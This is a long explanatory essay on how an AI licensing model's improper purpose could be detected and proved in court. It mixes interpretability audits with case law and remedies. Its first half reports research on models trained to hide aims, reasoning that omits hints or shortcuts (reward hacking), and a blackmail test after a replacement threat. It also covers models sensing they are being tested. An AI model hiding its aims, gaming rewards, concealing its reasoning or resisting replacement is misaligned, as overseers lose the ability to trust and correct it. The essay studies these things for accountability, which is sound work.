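*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the aim a model had been trained to hide. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with it. The successful teams searched the training data, examined the model's features and used methods that got around its training to hide the aim. One such method was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model had learned to hide its aim when answering as an assistant, but it could reveal information about it when writing as the user.

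The training data seems to have mattered most. In a later version of the experiment, an AI agent replaced the human teams. It could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same documents as the model, but not with one trained on data that left out the invented paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that the tool had mainly been a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. The engineer's costings were much the same kind of evidence in the Randwick road case.

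### Audits in 2026

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment to see whether an investigator could find the aim without the training data. According to Anthropic, an AI agent that could talk to the model and read descriptions of its activations succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the descriptions, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other tools for examining the model's internals. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found that the descriptions linked this to "known reward model biases".

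The result depended on where in the model the researchers looked. Descriptions from just before the middle layer mentioned reward models, while those from about two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual preferences but not the aim behind them. An expert who read only the later layer would have found the pattern without learning its purpose. Agents that could search the documents from the first stage of training often found the invented paper almost immediately, so the descriptions were nearly a distraction for them.

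Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of foreign policy. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour per attempt and succeeded if any of them was right.

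*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested a newer method, which retrains a limited number of a model's weights, on smaller models with some of the same behaviours. It reports success on all seven models, but the researchers had started with 13 and kept only those that clearly showed the planted behaviour. A model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model did. Nobody can screen a real licensing system this way without already knowing what is wrong with it.

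| Audit | Investigator and method | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, 2025 | Human teams with different levels of access | 3 of 4 teams |
| Same hidden aim, 2026, no training data | AI agent with descriptions of activations | 12–15% of attempts |
| Same hidden aim, 2026, no training data | AI agent with other tools | Under 3% of attempts |
| *AuditBench* | AI agent with ordinary conversation | 35.5% of attempts |
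| *AuditBench* | AI agent with the best prompting tool | 58.0% of attempts |
| *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours* | Limited retraining, screened models only | 7 of 7 models |

The rates in the table are not directly comparable, because a preference for flattery is easier to find than a single aim behind dozens of habits. Surprisingly, the best tools in *AuditBench* sent each model a large and varied set of prompts and gave the agent the results, without examining the model's internals. Tools that read or altered activations helped with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse using these tools than with conversation alone.

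One planted behaviour was scepticism about laws regulating AI. For one group of models, the agent found this in one of 16 attempts through conversation, eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with two of the prompting tools. In another case, features related to programming contests were a good clue that the model cheated on programming tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The fruit seller's expert could fail in the same way, by finding an active feature for "correspondence" and never asking what the model would do to get less correspondence.

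### Planted aims and ordinary causes

In all these audits, researchers had deliberately put something in the model for the investigator to find. The audits are therefore a fairly good guide to cases where a developer hides a purpose, but a worse one to cases where a model picked up habits from old licensing files without anyone intending it.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma model said that a short piece of code produced random numbers from 2 to 9, when the actual range was 2 to 11. The code's author had named two variables "max" and "min", although "max" was not a maximum. The model got the range wrong in 26 of 30 tries, but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed the variables "a" and "b".

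The researchers collected many cases like this, in which an experiment had shown whether a change to the prompt changed the behaviour. They then asked an AI agent to predict the results, sometimes from the conversation alone and sometimes with one of three tools for reading activations. None of the tools improved its predictions, and trying different agents, settings and instructions didn't help either.

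The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. In cases where the change did matter, descriptions of the activations explicitly mentioned the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims tested. Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviour is easier to find because it leaves concepts in the activations that are unrelated to the prompt. For example, a model that mentions reward models while writing a recipe immediately looks suspicious.

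The market model would not stand out like that. The fruit seller's complaint is in her file, so the expert would expect to see a signal for complaints whether or not the model decided against her because of it. He would learn more by removing the complaint and running the file again. Karvonen and colleagues did not test methods that alter activations, because these come too close to simply running the experiment. Their result is therefore not evidence against changing a signal to see its effect.

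Reading the activations may still help to find documents. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, descriptions of its activations suggested it was treating the user as a Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In the market case, a similar clue might lead the expert to the retired officer's files. But Karvonen and colleagues found that, in this and three other published examples, another AI model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

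### Written reasoning as a statement of reasons

Many models produce written reasoning, also called chain of thought, before answering. If the market model writes that the fruit seller "has complained twice and is likely to do so again" and then recommends refusal, a judge will naturally treat that statement as the model's reason. Reasoning that mentions only gas safety is harder to interpret.

Written reasoning can be very useful for detecting misconduct. In March 2025, *CoT Monitoring* described how OpenAI used GPT-4o to read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, and look for cheating on programming tasks. This could be far more effective than watching only what o3-mini did, because o3-mini often wrote down what it was about to do, as an official might in an email.

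Reasoning that leaves something out is much weaker evidence. Researchers test whether models leave things out by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model answers B with the hint but not without it, the hint mattered, and an honest account of its reasoning would mention it. In a 2025 Anthropic study of this kind, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, the models disclosed the hints they had used in only 25% to 39% of cases, according to Longterm Wiki.

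Those models are old now, but the rates show how misleading an omission could be in the market example. The complaint record changed the result for 38 traders. If the market model's reasoning mentioned the record equally rarely, it would do so in only about 10 to 15 of those cases. The council could then produce more than 20 refusals whose written reasons looked proper.

Training can make this worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which the model's written reasoning affected its score. The researchers looked for shortcuts, or ways of getting a good score without properly doing the task. References to them in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the model kept taking them. The share of shortcuts it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

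Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the same period. References to shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the scoring had no access to the reasoning, so pressure on the reasoning probably made them rarer in the first run. Google did not use the first run in any model it released.

A market developer could easily produce the same effect. Suppose council officers object to recommendations that mention complaints, and the developer trains the model to stop mentioning them. The model may learn to leave complaints out of its reasoning but still let them affect its recommendations. A judge who wants to rely on written reasoning therefore needs to know whether anyone trained the model to make that reasoning look better. If someone did, their reasons may be better evidence of an improper purpose than anything the model wrote.

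*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that if a model's reasoning is misleading, people may see it behave badly and wrongly conclude that it did not intend to. For example, a licensing model that acted for an improper purpose could appear to have made an honest mistake about safety because its reasoning discusses only safety.

Newer models also seem to need written reasoning less. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps. He noted that OpenAI had found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less informative for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model may therefore never write out the steps that matter to a refusal, even if nobody has tried to hide them.

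A model's activations can sometimes show what its written reasoning leaves out. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer is going to replace it and that he is having an affair. In one run, it decided not to blackmail him, and its reasoning did not mention that it might be in a test. But a tool's description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check this description directly, so they rewrote the prompts of several tests to make them more realistic. Signs of suspicion in the activations generally became less common, as one would expect if the tool was detecting something real.

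Across many runs of the blackmail test, the tool detected suspicion less often than suspicion appeared in the written reasoning, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 points from each very long response. An expert should therefore check both the tool's results and the written reasoning, and should not treat finding nothing in one as proof that nothing is there.

If the council asked the market model why it refused the fruit seller, the answer would probably be closer to an outsider's opinion than to a first-hand account. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers, and the models became much better at it. But when the researchers trained each model on the same information about the other, it predicted the other's behaviour just as well. The models showed no sign of special access to their own workings.

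### How much does one positive result prove?

As an invented example, suppose an expert has a detector for the aim of reducing complaints. It gives a positive result for 90% of models that have the aim and for 5% of models that do not, and 2% of licensing models have the aim. If the detector gives a positive result for the market model, the probability that the model has the aim is only about 27%, because models without the aim are so much more common that they produce most of the positive results.

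Out of 10,000 licensing models, 200 would have the aim and the detector would catch 180 of them. It would also give false alarms for 490 of the other 9,800. That makes 670 positive results, of which 180 are correct:

180 ÷ (180 + 490) ≈ 27%

In most civil cases, a claimant must prove her case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not to be true. The detector's result makes the aim about 13 times as likely as it was before, but the probability is still only 27%, so the fruit seller has not met this standard.

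Now suppose the expert tells the model that complaints will stop anyway, and its refusals of complainants fall sharply. If that result is ten times as likely when the model has the aim as when it does not, the odds improve from 180 to 490 to 1,800 to 490:

1,800 ÷ (1,800 + 490) ≈ 79%

This is comfortably above the balance of probabilities. But the calculation works only if the two findings are independent, meaning that a false alarm in one does not make a false alarm in the other more likely. Two tools that read the same activations may well make the same mistake. If the second tool always agreed with the first, the probability would stay at 27%.

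The answer also depends heavily on how likely the improper aim seemed before the test. If other evidence had already put that probability at 20%, a single positive result would raise it to about 82%. Nobody knows how many licensing models have improper aims, so the two sides' experts could agree on the detector's accuracy but start from different probabilities and reach opposite conclusions.

The false alarm rate may be almost as uncertain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this rate for their tool, which detects whether a model suspects it is being tested. The tool flagged two of 50 ordinary programming sessions, or 4%, and both were conversations about designing tests. With only 50 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. If the market detector's false alarm rate were equally uncertain, the probability after one positive result could be as high as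 79% or as low as 12%.

Trying many detectors, like trying many wordings of a prompt, raises the risk of a false alarm. If ten unrelated detectors each have a 5% false alarm rate, the chance that at least one flags an innocent model is about 40%.

### Is a represented concept a purpose?

The calculation assumed a tool that can detect a model's aim. Existing tools mostly detect concepts, and researchers disagree about how much the presence of a concept shows about what the model is trying to do.

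There is good evidence that some concepts inside models affect what the models do. Anthropic researchers developed a tool called the Jacobian lens to read concepts from a model's middle layers. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, it showed that models have a small "workspace" of concepts that they can put into words, and that these concepts play a causal role in multi-step reasoning. The rabbit in the couplet seems to have played a similar role, because the model represented the word before needing it, and changing the representation often changed the ending. If "fewer complaints" appeared in the market model's activations before each refusal, and removing it led to approvals, the concept would be hard to dismiss as a passing association.

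A concept can affect a decision without being its aim, as Chalmers's distinction between concepts and attitudes implies. The model might represent "fewer complaints" only because it predicts that result, just as an officer closing a dangerous stall might expect fewer letters about it.

The real aim might also lie behind the apparent one. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview by The Cognitive Revolution, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, suggests that current models mostly seek rewards, or whatever they expect will score well with the person or program grading them, and do not secretly pursue a lasting goal. But he accepts that a model with a lasting goal could in principle behave identically.

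Suppose the market model was trained on officers' approvals and rejections of its recommendations, and those officers wanted complainants gone. The model may now refuse complainants because it predicts that officers will approve, not to reduce complaints. The expert could test this by telling the model that a new officer dislikes such refusals. If the refusals stop, even though they would still have reduced complaints, the model was probably seeking approval. Any improper purpose would then be the old officers'.

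A concept represented in a model is evidence of a purpose if changing it changes the decision, and if its effect depends on whether refusing would bring about the outcome it represents. The case for a purpose is much stronger if a signal for "fewer complaints" lowers the fruit seller's score only when a refusal would stop her complaining. If the signal lowers her score even when she is about to retire and would stop complaining anyway, it looks more like a habit.

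### What researchers thought of the methods in late 2026

By then, leading research teams had become less ambitious about explaining models completely. Smith and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving particular safety problems. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. His team had once aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts, but now spent more time on practical work, including investigations of misconduct by AI systems. He wrote that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what drove its decision, which is close to what a judge would ask.

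The tools were still changing quickly. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) published an improved version of the Jacobian lens in *Circuits Updates*. The original averaged measurements from many places in a text, and some were noisy enough to spoil the average. The new version sorted activations into groups and mostly discarded the groups that gave poor readings. It found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but Ayonrinde and Lindsey asked readers to treat the results as preliminary, like findings a colleague shares at a lab meeting. An expert who had used the older version on the fruit seller's file a few months earlier might have got a different reading.

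Karvonen and colleagues were unsure why the tools they tested had failed. Activations may not contain enough information to show what caused a decision, in which case researchers would have to study the weights or trace the calculation from layer to layer. It is also possible that the information is there and better tools could find it. They noted that AI companies mostly use these tools on questions that nobody can check in another way, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so, and that the companies usually hedge when they report the results. A model's purpose in refusing a licence is also partly impossible to check in another way, although the fruit seller's expert can rerun the model on her file with the complaint removed.

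## How could an improper purpose be proved in court, and what could the court order?

Karen Lawrence won an improper-purpose case against Croydon council in south London in 2026, largely by relying on the mayor's public statements. The council had closed roads to through traffic in six neighbourhoods, first as a trial and then, from March 2024, permanently. Cameras enforced the closures, and the penalties raised a lot of money. According to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court quashes low traffic neighbourhood schemes made permanent by London borough*, Mr Justice Pepperall asked whether she had shown, on the balance of probabilities, that the council's dominant purpose was unlawful. He called this a question of fact.

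An officer's report had identified modest benefits for safety and health. If the judge had believed that the cabinet acted for those reasons and ignored the revenue, he would have dismissed the claim. But the mayor, Jason Perry, had criticised the schemes in opposition, and both before and after the vote he said that the budget constrained him. One of these remarks was hearsay from a newspaper report, but the council did not contradict it. The judge found that the main purpose was to protect the revenue, so he set the orders aside.

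The fruit seller would have the same burden of proof, but she would probably have no revealing remarks from a mayor to use as evidence. Her council's officers may be able to swear truthfully that they wanted a safe market.

### The presumption that officials act properly

Judges generally start by assuming that officials have acted lawfully, which American lawyers call the presumption of regularity. According to the legal affairs site Lawfare, this means a court accepts the government's stated reasons as its true ones unless the challenger produces substantial evidence of irregularity, bad faith or pretext (a false reason that hides the real one). The court also normally looks only at the agency's official record of the decision.

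The U.S. Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Department of Commerce v. New York* shows how much evidence it can take to overcome the presumption. The Secretary of Commerce wanted the 2020 census to ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. During the lawsuit, the government had to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material to the record.

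Those pages showed that the Secretary had begun work on the question about a week after taking office, with no hint of the Voting Rights Act. His policy director did not know why the Secretary wanted it but thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". Officials unsuccessfully approached two other bodies that had nothing to do with voting rights. The Justice Department asked for the data only after the Secretary had contacted the Attorney General, and Commerce staff helped with its letter. The Justice Department then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

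Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, saw nothing wrong with any single step. A new Secretary may arrive with a policy in mind and look for support for it, and an agency may have unstated reasons alongside its stated ones. But here the only stated reason "seems to have been contrived". The Court did not hold that the census question itself was unlawful. It sent the decision back to the department for a proper explanation, and the census went ahead without the question.

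Justice Thomas, joined by two other justices, objected that the Court had never before invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of the agency's otherwise adequate reason. He warned that political opponents can easily accuse officials of hidden motives, and that courts could face endless disputes over disclosure.

The majority had said that judges need not "exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". The U.S. Supreme Court repeated that line in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), about the President's attempt to fire a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, but decided the case on the narrower ground that she had received no proper notice or chance to respond. Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the "Presumption of Regularity"* reads the ruling as allowing judges to examine a president's motives, but accepts that the ruling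 may only set a high threshold for dismissing a governor. By March 2026, according to Just Security's *What the Presumption of Regularity's Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action*, courts had expressed distrust of the federal government's factual claims in 90 cases. That distrust responds to one administration's conduct, and a market council could fairly say that this has nothing to do with the council's own licensing officers.

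The fruit seller's refusal letter has a similar mismatch, since it cites safety and order although she was refused because of her complaints. If the officer believed the score, nobody contrived the reason. A judge could still reject it, because a false reason doesn't help anyone check the decision, even if the officer gave it honestly.

Getting that far is harder, because an American court will look outside the official record only after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior", and the documents she needs to make that showing may be the ones she is asking for. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Judicial Review of Pretextual National Security Rationales* (2026) notes that unexplained departures from established practice, or inconsistencies in the record, can be enough.

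### Circumstantial evidence

The standard American list of evidence of an improper purpose comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Corp.* (1977). A non-profit developer wanted to build homes for people with low and moderate incomes in a nearly all-white suburb of Chicago. The village refused to change the site's zoning, which allowed only single-family houses. To win under the Constitution, the challengers had to show that race was "a motivating factor" in the refusal, but not the only or main one.

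A very stark racial pattern can occasionally prove an improper purpose by itself. Usually a court also needs other evidence, such as the history of the decision, the events just before it, and any departure from normal procedure. It can also consider whether the factors the authority usually relies on favoured a different decision, and read minutes, reports and statements from the time. Judges may call officials to explain their motives only in extraordinary cases, because such questioning intrudes on another branch of government.

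The challengers lost. The site had been zoned for single-family houses since 1959, and the village had followed its usual procedure and held two extra hearings. Its policy of allowing flats mainly as a buffer between houses and businesses predated the proposal, and the village had applied it fairly consistently.

Consistency is less reassuring when a computer decides, because a system can mark down every complainant without ever departing from its procedure. The fruit seller would do better to look for departures by people, such as a manager who skipped the usual trial before buying the system or raised the threshold the day after an angry letter arrived. The pattern of decisions may also be stronger evidence than it was in Arlington Heights, because a computer makes many similar decisions and an expert can rerun them.

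If the challengers had proved that race played a part, the village would have had to show that it would have refused anyway. The Court applied the same rule that day in a case about a teacher's free speech. This rule would help the fruit seller a great deal if she could prove that her council had wanted to punish complainants. The council would have to show that it would have made the same decision anyway, even though she scores 68 without her complaints and the threshold is 60.

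### Which records matter, and who has them

In the NEH grants case, the prompt and spreadsheets survived and showed what the officials wanted. The fruit seller needs similar records, but two organisations probably hold them.

| Record | What it could show | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and thresholds, with dates | What people asked the system to do, and what they knew when they changed it | The council, but the developer for any hidden standing instructions |
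| Purchase documents and trial results | Why the council automated, and why it chose this product | Both |
| Training data and training objective | Whether the developer penalised complaints or copied old refusals | The developer, though the old files came from the council |
| Version history | Which model scored her, and what changed afterwards | The developer |
| Logs of each decision | The facts the system received, its score and any written reasoning | Either, depending on whose servers it runs on |
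| Overrides and approval times | Whether officers used their own judgement, and whom they spared | The council |
| Warnings about the system, and replies | When the council learned of the pattern | The council |

As soon as possible, her lawyer should ask both organisations to preserve these records, including the version of the model that scored her. Sales expects design documents and training manuals to become more important in judicial review as public bodies automate.

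### English procedure and Lord Sales's suggestions

English judicial review was not designed for disputes about whether a decision had an improper purpose. The court rarely hears witnesses and does not normally order the public body to hand over documents. Instead, the body has a duty of candour, which requires it to explain the relevant facts and its reasoning even when they damage its case.

Sales gave three reasons why a system may be opaque: its developer may be keeping it secret, the people examining it may be unable to read code, or it may be too complex for anyone to understand. A judge can deal with secrecy by ordering disclosure and with lack of skill by hearing an expert, but neither will necessarily help with complexity. He made several suggestions in his November 2025 lecture, which is not legally binding.

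| Problem | The law now | What Sales suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell why the system refused her | The council must still use its power for a proper purpose | Courts might adjust how they review a decision according to how opaque the system is |
| She lacks the information to start a case | Candour applies when she asks the court for permission to bring it | Candour should apply earlier, before she files anything |
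| The evidence is technical | Courts admit experts where reasonably required, for example over a serious technical error | Courts should be more willing to admit experts, and may need to let lawyers cross-examine them |
| The council knows more than she does | She has the burden of proof, but a judge may draw inferences if an obvious witness is missing | If there are signs of a systemic problem, the council should have to explain the system and its results |
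| A pattern takes time to appear | She must act promptly, and within three months, unless the court extends the limit | Courts should extend the limit more readily |

The change to the duty of candour would be smaller than it looks. Fordham (2025), in *The View from the Bench*, points to a ruling that the duty already applies at the permission stage, when a judge decides whether a claim is arguable enough to proceed. The law firm DAC Beachcroft explains that the court needs enough information at that stage to decide accurately, and may hold a lack of candour against the public body. The cases also give some support for an earlier start. Still, the fruit seller has to persuade a judge that her claim is arguable, and she may be unable to if she does not know that complaints affect the score.

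The duty of candour falls on the council, not on the developer. The council cannot reveal a training objective it has never seen, though its contract may entitle it to ask the developer for it. A court can order an outside company to produce documents, but the claimant would have to know roughly what to ask for.

Moving the burden of explanation to the council would probably help her most. Sales noted that courts already expect a party to explain matters that only it knows about. In a 2023 case from the Bahamas, a campaign group said that an order to provide security for its opponents' legal costs would end its case. The group failed to prove this because it gave no information about supporters who might pay.

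He did not say what should happen if a council honestly replies that nobody can explain the score. A judge might then draw the *Padfield* inference that there was no good reason for the refusal.

### Trade secrets

A developer may object that its model is a trade secret. In disputes between competitors, English courts deal with this by using confidentiality rings, which let only named lawyers and experts see the material. Sales thought judges might have to use these rings for AI systems too.

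European data protection law gives people a separate right to information. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case in the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a bad risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good, and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest.

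The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because she would not understand either. The Austrian court could find it enough to tell her how much the result would have changed with different personal data.

If a company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The court held that this was incompatible with EU law because a regulator or court must weigh the interests in each case.

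The fruit seller would learn from such an explanation that she would have scored 68 without her complaints, but not why complaints lower the score. The right also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so the council could argue that its officer made the decision. The officer would then have to show that he did more than approve a list. British courts no longer have to follow new rulings of the EU court, though they may take them into account.

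### Reasons given after the event

Once the fruit seller sues, the council will have a strong incentive to find a better reason for refusing her. Courts are suspicious of reasons offered later, even when officials are sincere, because people tend to remember a decision in a way that answers the criticism of it. Sales explained that if an English public body had to give reasons when it made its decision, it ordinarily cannot add to or change them later, particularly if no record from the time supports the new version. If it gave no reasons at the time, courts have sometimes accepted a later explanation.

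He thought courts should in principle be more flexible about automated decisions, since having to give reasons on the spot may slow a system down. But they should be careful, especially if the responsible official cannot explain the result.

A model's own explanation deserves at least as much caution. If the council asks the model in June why it refused the fruit seller in March, the model writes a new explanation, and experiments suggest that models have little special insight into how they work. The council could also ask 20 times and give the court the most reassuring answer. Reasoning that the model wrote in March is better evidence because nobody was preparing for a lawsuit yet, but it may leave out factors that affected the decision.

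An expert who reruns the March version of the system in June is checking what affected the original refusal, not inventing a new reason for it. The other side can repeat the test.

### Technical evidence about AI systems

Judges in *Bridges* and the NEH case relied mostly on documents and simple figures, and the patients in the nH Predict case did not get the program's source code.

A committee of the US federal courts proposed a new rule of evidence for machine output. Under the wording in the UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, output offered without an expert witness would have to meet the standards for expert testimony, which require enough facts and a reliable method, reliably applied. The rule could have covered a printout from a tool that describes a model's activations, if the fruit seller's lawyer gave it to the judge without calling an expert witness.

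The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments on proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. The committee that oversees the Advisory Committee sent the rule back for revision and further study in June 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that no version can take effect for at least three years. In the meantime, a party can call an expert under the existing rule.

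It is unclear whether any court has admitted interpretability evidence. An American judge deciding whether to admit it would probably ask how often the method is wrong and whether other researchers accept it. Both questions are hard to answer for a tool that researchers have tested mainly on models with planted aims. The fruit seller's expert would have an easier time with the test that removes her complaints and reruns her file, because a judge can follow it without knowing what an activation is. He would be wise to present any evidence from inside the model as support for that result.

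### Setting aside one refusal

Even if the fruit seller wins, the judge can decline to set the refusal aside, though Sales said that in practice the judge needs a good reason.

Under a statute passed in 2015, an English court must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct. This rule should not prevent the fruit seller from getting a remedy, because the rerun shows that she would have kept her licence without the complaints. The trader who blocked a fire lane still falls below the threshold without his complaint, with a score of 51, so the council could use his rerun to argue that the court should refuse him a remedy. He could reply that the rerun shows only what a flawed model would have done, and that a fair-minded officer might have decided differently.

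If the court sets the refusal aside, the council must decide again without repeating its mistake. The same model would give her a score of 58 again. Judges usually let the public body choose its method, but a ruling that the score was unlawful would in effect require the council to decide without it or correct the system first. Ideally, an officer who has never seen the score would read her file.

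### Setting aside thousands

Complaints changed the result for 38 of the 2,000 traders in the market example. Few people would want a court to set aside all 2,000 decisions, since most of the traders kept their licences. The council could sensibly reconsider its decisions on the 60 complainants it refused, which might take a few days.

The same error rate in a national system with two million decisions would mean 60,000 files. At half an hour each, they would take 30,000 hours, or a year's work for about 18 officers.

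English judges have said that predictions of chaos will not deter them from enforcing the law. But Sales found it difficult to identify a case in which a court granted a remedy that it expected to cause chaos, and in several cases judges have refused a remedy partly because of the disruption it would cause. He suggested that courts may have to design orders that do justice to the claimant and give the public body time to fix the problem, without forcing it to scrap an expensive and generally effective system.

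Parliament gave the courts clearer powers to do this in 2022, when it allowed them to delay the effect of setting a decision aside or to limit its effect on the past. A delay could suit the council's case, because officers could keep the market running while they reread the files. Limiting the effect on the past would be much harsher, since it could leave traders who had already lost their licences without a remedy.

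A court's ruling may have consequences beyond the decisions it sets aside. In the Croydon case, the judge set aside only the orders made in 2024, but Highways News' *High Court judge orders end to Croydon's 'unlawful' LTNs* reported that the council might have to refund every fine since 2020.

A claimant can also challenge the system itself instead of the decision to refuse her. According to Sales, a 2021 Supreme Court ruling allows this if it is clear from the outset that a policy will lead to unlawful treatment in a material and identifiable number of cases. A written rule that deducts ten points for a complaint would probably qualify, because its effect is clear from its wording. A trained model is less suited to this kind of challenge if its effect appears only in statistics, since the Supreme Court did not want judges to do statistical exercises to decide whether a policy is fair.

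Judges have no formal procedure for reviewing all of one algorithm's decisions together. Sales suggested using a few pilot cases or group litigation, and raised the possibility of referring such problems to an expert commission that could examine the code. Without one of these, the other 59 complainants might each have to bring a claim, and most could miss the three-month limit before learning that they had a claim.
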